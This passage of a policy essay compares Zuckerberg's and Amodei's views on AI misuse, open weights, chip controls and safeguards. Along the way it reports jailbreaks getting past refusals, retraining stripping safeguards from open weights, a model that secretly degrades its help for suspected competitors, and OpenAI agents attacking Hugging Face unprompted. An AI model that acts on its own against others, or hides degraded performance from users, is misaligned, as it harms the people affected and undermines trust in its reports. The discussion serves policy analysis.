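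Glimmer is more literally a personal AI than Muse Spark because it can run entirely on a machine the user owns. Hugging Face recommended it for personal assistants and private documents. The same privacy also protects scammers who use it to write to their victims.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. The risk of misuse depends partly on what the smaller model learned. A developer can train it on programming and conversation but leave out virology, and a user would then have to supply the missing knowledge, which is much harder than removing a refusal.

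Glimmer may also fall outside the framework. Meta promises a safety report for each release of "Frontier AI", which includes any model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 30 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold only after about 556 trillion tokens, roughly 35 times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

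A fixed compute threshold also covers fewer models of a given capability as training becomes more efficient. When Muse Spark launched, Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it could match the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

A small model can still count as frontier AI if it is as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Muse Spark is one such model, so it matters how much of Muse Spark's ability Glimmer kept. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) called the two "nearly identical". Glimmer is so much smaller that this is unlikely to hold for everything they can do, but if they were nearly identical in biology, Glimmer would need the same scrutiny as Muse Spark.

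Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta would also publish an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within weeks. This release would be a harder test of Meta's framework. Meta had found the previous version capable enough to reach the high level in biology before safeguards, and had relied on refusals and monitoring to reduce the risk, but neither would restrain someone who downloads the weights.

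To keep to its own rules, Meta would have to show that an open version was safe even after a skilled user retrained it. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, or publish a version that had never learned it. It might also argue that other open models already offer the same help, as its April comparison partly suggests. This argument would be the easiest option and the least reassuring, because every developer could use it to justify matching the most dangerous model already available.

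Muse Spark 1.1's improved resistance to jailbreaks can't justify the change, because it mainly protects the hosted model. Competition explains the timing better. eWeek linked the announcement to the rapid progress of Chinese open models, and Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This is consistent with Meta's caution in 2025 having been partly commercial. The caution could still have been sincere, since Meta may have found a way to make Muse Spark 1.2 safe to publish.

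Zuckerberg had argued in July 2026 for "putting the power of tech into more people's hands, not fewer", Oman Observer reported. In the long essay that accompanied Glimmer, he complained that American developers are at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, including in the data they may use for training, and he wanted American policy to reduce these barriers, according to Nolan. Easier access to data would help American labs build stronger open models but would not make those models harder to misuse, though labs could still test them carefully for misuse.

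The essay supplied the theory of defence that the memo lacked. It returned to the argument of the 2024 letter, describing "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*).

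## Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace": restriction aimed at states

Unlike Zuckerberg, who hopes that a balance of power will keep people safe, Amodei wants an imbalance, at least between countries. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he proposes that democracies take the lead in AI and stop autocracies from getting the chips they would need to catch up. He proposes no comparable limits on individuals.

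### What the essay sets aside

"Machines of Loving Grace" describes a world in which "everything goes right" with AI, so Amodei deliberately leaves out most of the risks. He explains that he and Anthropic usually talk about risks because market forces will produce many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the dangers. In "The Adolescence of Technology", he later described the essay as depicting a civilisation that had already addressed the risks. His silence about malicious users therefore doesn't show that he thought they were harmless.

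"Machines of Loving Grace" says almost nothing about misuse by users. The essay and its 29 notes never mention terrorists, engineered diseases, open weights or an AI that turns down a user's request. Amodei comes closest to mentioning biological weapons when he predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all "natural infectious disease". He may have written "natural" to exclude diseases made on purpose, but his note to that sentence is about drug-resistant strains in hospitals. He thanks Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for warning about engineered pandemics, and credits him with a suggestion about food security.

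The AI Amodei describes would be very useful to an attacker because it can order materials, direct people and control laboratory equipment. LeCun doubted that a language model could supply the practical skill an attack requires, but this AI could supervise each experiment and learn from the result.

Amodei lists several limits on what even a brilliant AI can do, including the speed of the physical world, missing data and "constraints from humans", such as the rules on clinical trials. Someone growing a virus still has to wait for cells to divide, but can ignore the human constraints that bind the people developing a vaccine against it. So by Amodei's reasoning, one of the main limits on AI slows defenders more than attackers.

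His ideas about malaria raise a similar problem. He suggests wiping out mosquitoes with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population. He likes that this takes "one or a few centralized actions" instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. The ability to affect millions of people without their cooperation would also appeal to a malicious user.

### An AI that "would not want" to do harm

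One sentence in the essay could apply to a malicious user. Discussing human constraints, Amodei writes that many things are impossible without breaking laws or harming people, and that an aligned AI, one whose aims agree with human values, "would not want to do these things". If the AI isn't aligned, he adds, "we're back to talking about risks".

Alignment puts the barrier to misuse inside the model. An aligned AI would refuse to help a user poison someone, so nobody else would have to detect the plan. This would protect people before any harm occurs, without a company reading users' messages. But the AI has to be aligned with more than its user, or it would adopt the poisoner's aim. Amodei must mean alignment in this broader sense, since he expects the AI to respect the law and other people.

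Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, doubts that developers know how to build this. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's essay, he writes that most work on harmful outputs has trained models "not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things". He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. A model that always refused harmful requests would prevent misuse about as well as one that had no wish to help with them. But jailbreaks still work on existing models, and a user could fool even a well-meaning model by splitting up a harmful task.

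Retraining could remove this barrier just as it removes refusals, so the barrier depends on keeping the weights private. The essay discusses how to keep chips from adversaries, but not how to keep weights private.

### How the entente strategy works

Amodei is more confident that AI will improve health than that it will improve politics. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy and peace, because it can help both the "good guys" and the "bad guys" in a conflict. LeCun uses the same words but expects the good guys to stay ahead, whereas Amodei thinks they will have to fight to do so. He worries that AI will be especially good at propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats.

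Amodei then divides the problem into conflict between countries and the struggle between democracy and autocracy within each country. Governments are the bad actors in both parts, so neither covers a lone attacker.

For conflict between countries, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a forthcoming RAND paper. It works roughly like this:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, including chips and the machines that make them.
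2. It expands its own AI quickly while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to that equipment.
3. It uses its better AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
4. It offers a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
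5. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated and eventually do better by accepting the same bargain.

Amodei hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues also urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in advanced AI.

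The strategy aims for a defensive lead, and Amodei explains more clearly than LeCun where that lead comes from and who maintains it. Governments can restrict access to the best chips, though not to the mathematics of AI, because only a few companies make those chips and customs officers can stop shipments.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that stricter policies could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. The policies would target chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and "distillation attacks", in which a lab collects an American model's answers through thousands of fake accounts and trains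 its own model on them.

### Malicious users inside a democracy

The entente strategy treats people differently according to which government they live under. A man in Manchester who wants to start an epidemic lives inside the coalition, so export controls don't apply to him. He also doesn't need thousands of chips, because he can rent access to a model someone else trained. Military superiority won't deter him, and if the coalition develops AI faster, he will have a better model sooner.

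Chip controls could still hinder him indirectly. Anthropic points out that Chinese labs often release open weights, and their models' safeguards may be weak even before anyone removes them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

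Suppose a hosted American model becomes able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. If Chinese labs are six months behind, the man in Manchester might download an equally capable model six months later. If chip controls keep them 24 months behind, other people have 18 more months to prepare. But if a company inside the coalition publishes the weights of such a model, he can get it immediately, and Amodei's 2024 essay doesn't ask the coalition's members to keep their weights private.

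In 2026, Amodei described the danger from individual attackers in "The Adolescence of Technology" and added measures against them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* again proposes a coalition of democracies, but Amodei now wants its police and intelligence agencies to help each other find terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons. He also wants independent testers to check the largest models for dangerous abilities, including in biology and hacking, and governments to have the power to block a model's release. These measures could stop the man in Manchester, and they would work just as well without a lead over China.

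### An AI Popović in everyone's pocket

The essay presents personal AI as a political weapon only once, in its discussion of autocracy within countries. Amodei imagines a "superhumanly effective AI version" of Srđa Popović in everyone's pocket. Popović helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and has written about how to rally people against a dictator.

Amodei thinks repressive governments survive by denying people "common knowledge". Suppose 800 people in a town hate the president, and each would join a protest if she expected at least 500 others. If each thinks she is almost alone, nobody comes. An AI that helped them learn what their neighbours think could bring out all 800 without changing anyone's opinion of the president.

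The same method could help gather a mob to attack a minority, since people who are afraid to attack first may join in if they expect hundreds of others to do so. A foreign government could also use it to stir up unrest in a democracy. The AI would have to judge what the crowd intends to do.

The AI would also have to decide which laws to obey. Amodei expects an aligned AI not to want to break the law, but organising a protest is often illegal under a dictatorship. An AI that obeyed every law could not help dissidents do this, but if it ignored any law its user considered illegitimate, it would also help militants.

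A developer could base the distinction on methods, so that the AI would help anyone plan a strike or a march but refuse to help anyone make a bomb. This would barely restrict someone like Popović, whose methods are nonviolent. It would be less effective against a mob that already has petrol and matches and only needs to agree on a time.

Whether a developer could keep the tool from violent groups depends mainly on where the model runs. Amodei writes that democracies could offer AI services that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor". That could mean a model hosted in a democracy, which the dissident reaches through an encrypted connection. Her government couldn't see her requests or control the model, but the developer could still refuse to help with a bombing and close the account of someone who kept asking.

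This arrangement would put the dissident at some risk. If the developer keeps records to recognise violent users, those records would amount to a list of the government's opponents, and the secret police will try to steal them. Without them, the developer will struggle to keep banned militants out.

With open weights, the AI could run on the dissident's own computer and keep working if the government shut down the internet. There would be no central records to steal, but the developer would have no way to exclude a violent group. Amodei doesn't choose between open weights and a hosted model, though a hosted model fits the rest of his strategy much better, because a coalition that wants to stay ahead of China can hardly publish its best model's weights.

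Anthropic's rules show how hard it is to help a dissident while excluding her government. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the company prohibits access from restricted regions such as China. It also turns away companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from those regions. Anthropic has reason to make its rules this broad, since government agents and rival labs can pose as ordinary customers. But the rules also exclude a democracy activist in Shanghai, the sort of person Amodei's AI Popović is meant to help.

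### Critics of the strategy and replies to them

Tegmark thinks the entente strategy would be disastrous for both sides. He argues that if democracies expand their AI quickly, China will do the same, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would end up no better off than the loser. He expects someone to build AI that can do essentially all human mental work before anyone knows how to control it, and everyone would then lose.

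One reader replied that much depends on whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent dictatorship. Another pointed out that the two are connected, because a human dictator can rule through AI only if humans still control it:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(permanent dictatorship if humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

Suppose two people agree that dictatorship has a 50% chance if humans keep control. One thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, so she expects a 45% chance of dictatorship and a 10% chance of losing control. The other thinks humans have only a 20% chance of keeping control, so he expects a 10% chance of dictatorship and an 80% chance of losing control. She might reasonably support the entente strategy while he supports Tegmark, just because they disagree about how likely humans are to keep control.

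Tegmark would allow countries to develop only "tool AI", which he defines as AI people can control. He would also require developers to meet national safety standards, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. He thinks China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, and that its leaders seem more worried about human extinction from AI than Western leaders are. A reader asked what America should do if China clearly wanted to race anyway. America could either try to win or hope that China changed its mind, and neither option is attractive.

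Other readers objected that people can do enormous harm with AI they fully control. Tegmark replied that governments already restrict who may use plastic explosives, and that reasonable standards would presumably ban "fully unrestricted superassistants" too. His alternative would therefore limit what ordinary users in democracies can get, a limit that Amodei's 2024 essay doesn't propose.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma". When one country arms to defend itself, another may feel threatened and arm in response, so hostility towards China could create the danger he fears. LawAI, a research institute, argues that two countries have more reason to agree a truce when the race between them is close. If both got powerful AI at about the same time, neither could suddenly dominate the other.

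Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from a close race. It argues that companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, that governments would hesitate to regulate them, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on testing and still be ahead, but its companies might not do so because they also compete with each other. Amodei's strategy also requires China to accept a bargain while it is behind, when it might prefer to take greater risks to catch up.

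Critics also question whether the controls work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues against the idea that the AI race is zero-sum, with one country gaining only what the other loses. DeepSeek's cheap and capable model of January 2025 made many people think China no longer needed the best chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they had misunderstood, because the cost of AI had already been falling steadily across the industry.

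Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese labs fell behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the rivalry with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. This is a reason to examine Amodei's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Andreessen cites the same rivalry to oppose safety regulation, while Amodei now wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, so fear of China doesn't determine either policy.

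RAND, whose forthcoming paper Amodei had credited, has since published a different approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that America should concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it down. Part of the strategy is to make American AI systems more resilient.

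The entente strategy also gives democratic governments enormous power, which they could abuse. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that the strategy would require "extraordinarily wise decisions", and in 2026 he proposed legal limits, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also suggested that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. That would give citizens of a democracy some of the protection that the AI Popović is supposed to give dissidents, but for a much narrower purpose. The AI could help a man accused of planning a bombing with his legal defense and still refuse to tell him how to make a bomb.

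## Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology": restriction aimed at individual users

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026, Amodei discusses malicious users, whom his 2024 essay left out. The new essay covers five kinds of danger, including "misuse for destruction" by individuals and small groups. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

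In this part of the essay, Amodei supposes that engineers have solved the problem of rogue AI, so the geniuses in the data centre do what people ask, and that anyone can "rent" one. This is close to the assistant Zuckerberg promises in his memo for Meta, and Amodei agrees that it would do enormous good. But he worries that it would also help the few people who want to kill as many others as they can.

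Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had raised this worry 25 years earlier in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because these technologies don't require the rare materials that nuclear weapons do. Amodei thinks Joy was too pessimistic and rejects his proposal to give up whole areas of technology.

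### Motive and ability

Starting a deadly epidemic on purpose takes both the desire and the ability. Amodei argues that very few people have ever had both, and that people with the ability may even be less likely than others to have the desire. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a virus.

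Giving everyone an expert AI would give the loner a virologist's ability without the reasons a virologist has for restraint. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 100 million adults, 10,000 of them have the skill to start an epidemic, and one adult in 100,000 would like to start one.

| | People with the skill | Share of them who want to use it | Expected number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
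| Skilled people are a tenth as likely to want to | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Skill and motive are unrelated | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| AI gives everyone the skill | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

Amodei emphasises that AI would break the correlation between motive and ability. But in this example, removing the correlation multiplies the number of attackers by only ten, while giving everyone the skill multiplies it by another 10,000. His argument therefore depends little on his claim about the character of virologists.

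That helps him, because the evidence for the claim is mixed. He acknowledges in a note that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He replies that if only skilled people can succeed, those who succeed will be skilled, even if skilled people seldom want to kill. This explains the most difficult attacks well, but it explains terrorism in general less well, because much of it requires only a gun or a van.

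Amodei gives three examples of people who had both motive and ability. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease, though Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce Ebola. Its member Seiichi Endo had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but even he lacked the expertise and resources.

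LeCun doubts that a language model could supply such expertise, because practical skill isn't written down. Amodei fears that an AI could guide a beginner through making a weapon over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer by asking what happened and suggesting what to try next. If Amodei is right, the beginner wouldn't need to have the skill before starting.

### Biology and computer security

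LeCun expects good AIs to take down bad ones. Amodei writes, in a passage about rogue AI, that good AIs may not be an effective defence if the bad ones can use technologies that favour attack. He thinks biology favours attack because an infectious agent spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people.

If infections double every four days, a response that begins 40 days late faces about a thousand times as many cases (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Amodei hopes technology will eventually shift the balance towards defence, and he wants AI to help. Until then, he expects to rely mainly on preventing attacks.

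His most extreme example is mirror life. The molecules in living things have a handedness, as gloves do. An organism built from molecules of the opposite handedness might be indigestible to everything on Earth, so it could multiply unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that an AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time. He admits such risks are obscure but thinks their possible scale justifies taking them seriously.

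Amodei is less worried about computer security, although AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, including for state espionage. Cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and he sees "at least some hope" that defence can keep up with attack, or even outpace it, if people invest enough. This depends on defenders having comparable AI. He writes in a note that if one country had the world's most powerful AI, others would be unable to defend themselves, even in a field where neither attack nor defence has a natural advantage.

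By the time Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential" five months later, computer security had become his main evidence that AI was dangerous. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that the best models could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. He thought biological risks might soon follow and would be harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

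### Whether the danger is overstated

When Anthropic began warning about biological weapons in 2023, sceptics answered that all the information was already on Google. Amodei says this was never true, because Google lacks some key steps and much of the practical know-how. He also says that by the end of 2023, models were clearly providing more than Google could for some steps. LeCun told TIME the opposite in early 2024, citing a RAND study. That study tested slightly older models, and Amodei gives no figures for late 2023, so neither statement settles the disagreement.

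Sceptics then said that models offered theory but couldn't help anyone obtain a weapon. Amodei answers with Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements of uplift. By January 2026 he thought models without safeguards were close to being able to help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. The measurements are better evidence than the sceptics' general claim about Google, but Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

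Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people who could use AI to carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, would make it hard to choose victims, and wouldn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It would also take months of work, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He observes that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change. One widely reported biological attack could therefore inspire others. Even if only one in a thousand of the would-be attackers in the example above had enough patience, there would still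 be one attacker.

Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as AI makes one possible, but he is concerned about the total risk from millions of people over several years.

### The safeguards Amodei accepts

Amodei's first safeguard is to train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that mostly explains general values but also contains a few absolute prohibitions. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) explains that one of these forbids Claude to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, whatever the user's instructions. Andreessen fears that any restriction on an assistant will keep growing. A short, published list partly answers this concern, because outsiders can see when a company adds to it.

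Because users can get around the model's refusals, Anthropic added classifiers in mid-2025 to block answers related to biological weapons. Amodei writes that the classifiers are meant to stop extended, step-by-step help. People sometimes mistakenly think they have beaten one when they get the model to reveal a single fact, such as a virus's genome.

This makes the task easier for a developer that can see what its users ask. Suppose an attacker needs 20 separate pieces of advice, and the classifier independently misses one dangerous answer in five. The attacker would need about 100 attempts on average, and the classifier would block about 80 of them, giving the developer many chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

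Amodei worries that companies will remove the classifiers to save money. Observer cites a projection of $4.5 billion for Anthropic's 2025 revenue and a gross margin of 40%, which imply that providing its services costs about $2.7 billion. If all of that went to running models, and classifiers accounted for 5% of it, they would cost $135 million, or 3% of revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because only some models have classifiers that expensive.

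A company that dropped its classifiers would save their full cost but bear only a small part of the harm from an attack. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma, since each company might drop them even though all would be better off if everyone kept them. He therefore wants government to act.

In January, Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices. They exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. They also don't stop a malicious user directly, though the disclosures may reveal that a company has weak safeguards. He preferred to collect evidence before imposing stricter rules, because badly designed rules can waste effort and provoke a backlash, but he thought it might soon be time for a law specifically on biological weapons.

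By June Amodei considered transparency insufficient. In "Policy on the AI Exponential", he compared AI models to aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to carry passengers. He proposed independent tests for four risks: hacking, biological threats, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only because of these risks, with protections against political favouritism.

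Amodei would also require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He considers screening an addition to safeguards on AI. Meta later found that Muse Spark 1.1 had improved at evading such screening, which supports his view that screening isn't enough.

His remaining proposals would protect people after an attack begins. They include early detection, ultraviolet light that disinfects air, faster vaccines and better protective equipment. He also suggests that governments commit to a price they will pay for respirators and similar equipment in an emergency. Suppliers have little reason to stockpile equipment if they fear the government will seize it, and a guaranteed price would remove that fear.

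### Open weights

Amodei never mentions open weights in "The Adolescence of Technology". The users he describes rent their AI, but a user whom Claude refuses could download another company's model and run it without a classifier. Meta's tests of Muse Spark showed that by April 2026 at least one open-weight model was about as good as a leading hosted model on some steps towards a weapon.

Amodei has a partial reply. When discussing rogue AI, he writes that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best behave well, and he holds the same views on regulation for misuse. A law could cover American developers that publish their weights, but covering foreign ones would require other governments to cooperate. He is generally sceptical about international agreements on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks.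 An agreement could forbid publishing the weights of a model that makes such attacks easy, though he doesn't propose this.

Amodei's June proposals come closer to addressing the problem, because a power to block or reverse a release could cover publishing a model's weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open model would have to pass its tests before anyone could download it. Amodei also wants companies to protect their weights from theft, but he doesn't say when, if ever, they should publish them.

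Even without such rules, Anthropic's restrictions might delay an attack until a comparable open model appears, though the delay helps only if governments use it to prepare.

### Control by a few companies

If dangerous models have to stay on company servers, a few companies will control very powerful AI. LeCun considers this a greater danger than misuse. Amodei also takes it seriously and lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. He ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say, but warns that such companies could use their products to brainwash their users.

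Amodei explains in a note why he worries about different people seizing power than causing destruction. Anyone seizing power has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest are the most dangerous. Destruction takes little strength where attack is easier than defence, so the danger comes from the most numerous attackers, who are likely to be small. This is a good reply to Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, in which large institutions check small bad actors, because the institutions' greater strength may stop a small group from conquering a country but not from starting an epidemic.

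The two dangers also make each other harder to address. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". He wants outsiders to watch AI companies closely, and suggests companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. In June, he added that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. He cited as one check Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but said the industry should go further.

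Critics also question Amodei's position as a seller of the technology he fears. Quartz said the essay read partly as a "positioning statement", and *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objected that products like his would create the danger he describes. Amodei replies that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. This is a reason for a careful company to build it, but it doesn't determine who should be allowed to use it or when.

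### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of the risk of misuse. More than 40 technology companies initially received access through Project Glasswing, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 150.

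Participants could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before the public had a comparable model. They had the defensive lead that LeCun hopes for only because Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else. That lead also depended on security outside Anthropic. Crypto Valley Journal reported that someone gained unauthorised access to Mythos systems through a third party.

In June, Anthropic began offering one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use. If a user asks it about certain subjects, including some cybersecurity topics, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to it. Crypto Valley Journal reports that selected biology researchers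 could also use it without the biology restrictions.

This arrangement makes the AI's answers depend on who is asking, a consequence "The Adolescence of Technology" doesn't discuss. A vaccine researcher can get answers that would be too dangerous to give everyone. But Anthropic has to decide whom to trust, and a researcher at an unknown university may find it harder to qualify than one at a famous company.

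The safeguards also affect many harmless users. Anthropic said they would take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they would catch some innocent requests. If they took effect in 5% of sessions and one session in 100,000 were malicious, they would affect 50,000 of every million sessions, at most ten of which would be malicious.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. But he defended the release, arguing that without these safeguards Anthropic would have offered the public only Opus 4.8. If Fable sends a user to the older model 5% of the time, that user still has the better model the rest of the time.

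Some of Fable's restrictions are harder to justify as protection against malicious users. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days, which it says helps it detect new kinds of attack, and it promises not to train models on the data. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* noted that paying customers could opt out of retention with earlier models. The article also reported that Fable secretly becomes less useful when it detects someone trying to build a competing frontier model. A rival could misuse such a model or fail to control it, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's business. Because it is secret, users can't challenge it.

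Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its new model distinguishes two levels of biological and chemical danger. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the new model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

CB-2 matters most for groups that already have laboratories and money but lack a few exceptional scientists. The loner in Amodei's argument needs only the help described by CB-1. In January, Amodei wrote that models were approaching roughly that level. By September, Anthropic was selling the general public a model that had reached it, so it relied on refusals, classifiers and monitoring to keep that help from dangerous users.

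Anthropic was more permissive about computer security, where Amodei thinks defenders have a better chance. The new Fable lets everyone search source code for flaws, which helps both programmers and attackers. Its classifiers still block other risky uses, with a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors.

The same month, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Amodei's essay treats trained people like these as less likely to want such weapons. The scientists may not have wanted them, since research on a dangerous virus can serve a legitimate purpose as well as a harmful one. But the case shows why a developer can't trust people just because they have a relevant degree.

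### The essays on slowing AI down

In January, Amodei had called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or slow it substantially. By September 2026, he wanted companies to slow down, for two reasons other than misuse that he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to, which is an autonomy risk in the terms of his January essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* also mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* linked his appeal to growing fears of misuse.

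Amodei mainly wants to use the extra time from slower AI progress to make AI systems safer and easier to control. It could also give governments longer to prepare for biological attacks, provided that developers of open models slow down too. His proposal that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, might help more directly, because they could notice if a company quietly removed its classifiers to save money.

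Amodei returned to malicious users in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Amodei writes that whether someone can use an AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers use and how they test those safeguards. He adds that AI is likely to be among the best defenses against malicious use. Andreessen makes the same claim and concludes that developers should be free to build and publish as they like. Amodei instead proposes laws requiring developers to assess their models' risks and submit to testing and audits.

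## Whether defenders with the same AI keep up with attackers

Andreessen and Amodei both expect AI to be among the best defences against its own misuse. In theory, whether they are right may depend on how capable the AI has become. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when attackers and defenders both put more resources into the same contest, in some contests this helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

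### Why growth can help attackers first

An invading army can go around a wall that covers half of a country's border, so a wall that covers the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the Maginot Line, French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

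They apply the same reasoning to software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them, and the defenders' effort is enough to find *D*. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to have

zero days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

because each flaw he finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one the defenders missed. For a system with ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

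| Flaws the defenders find | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

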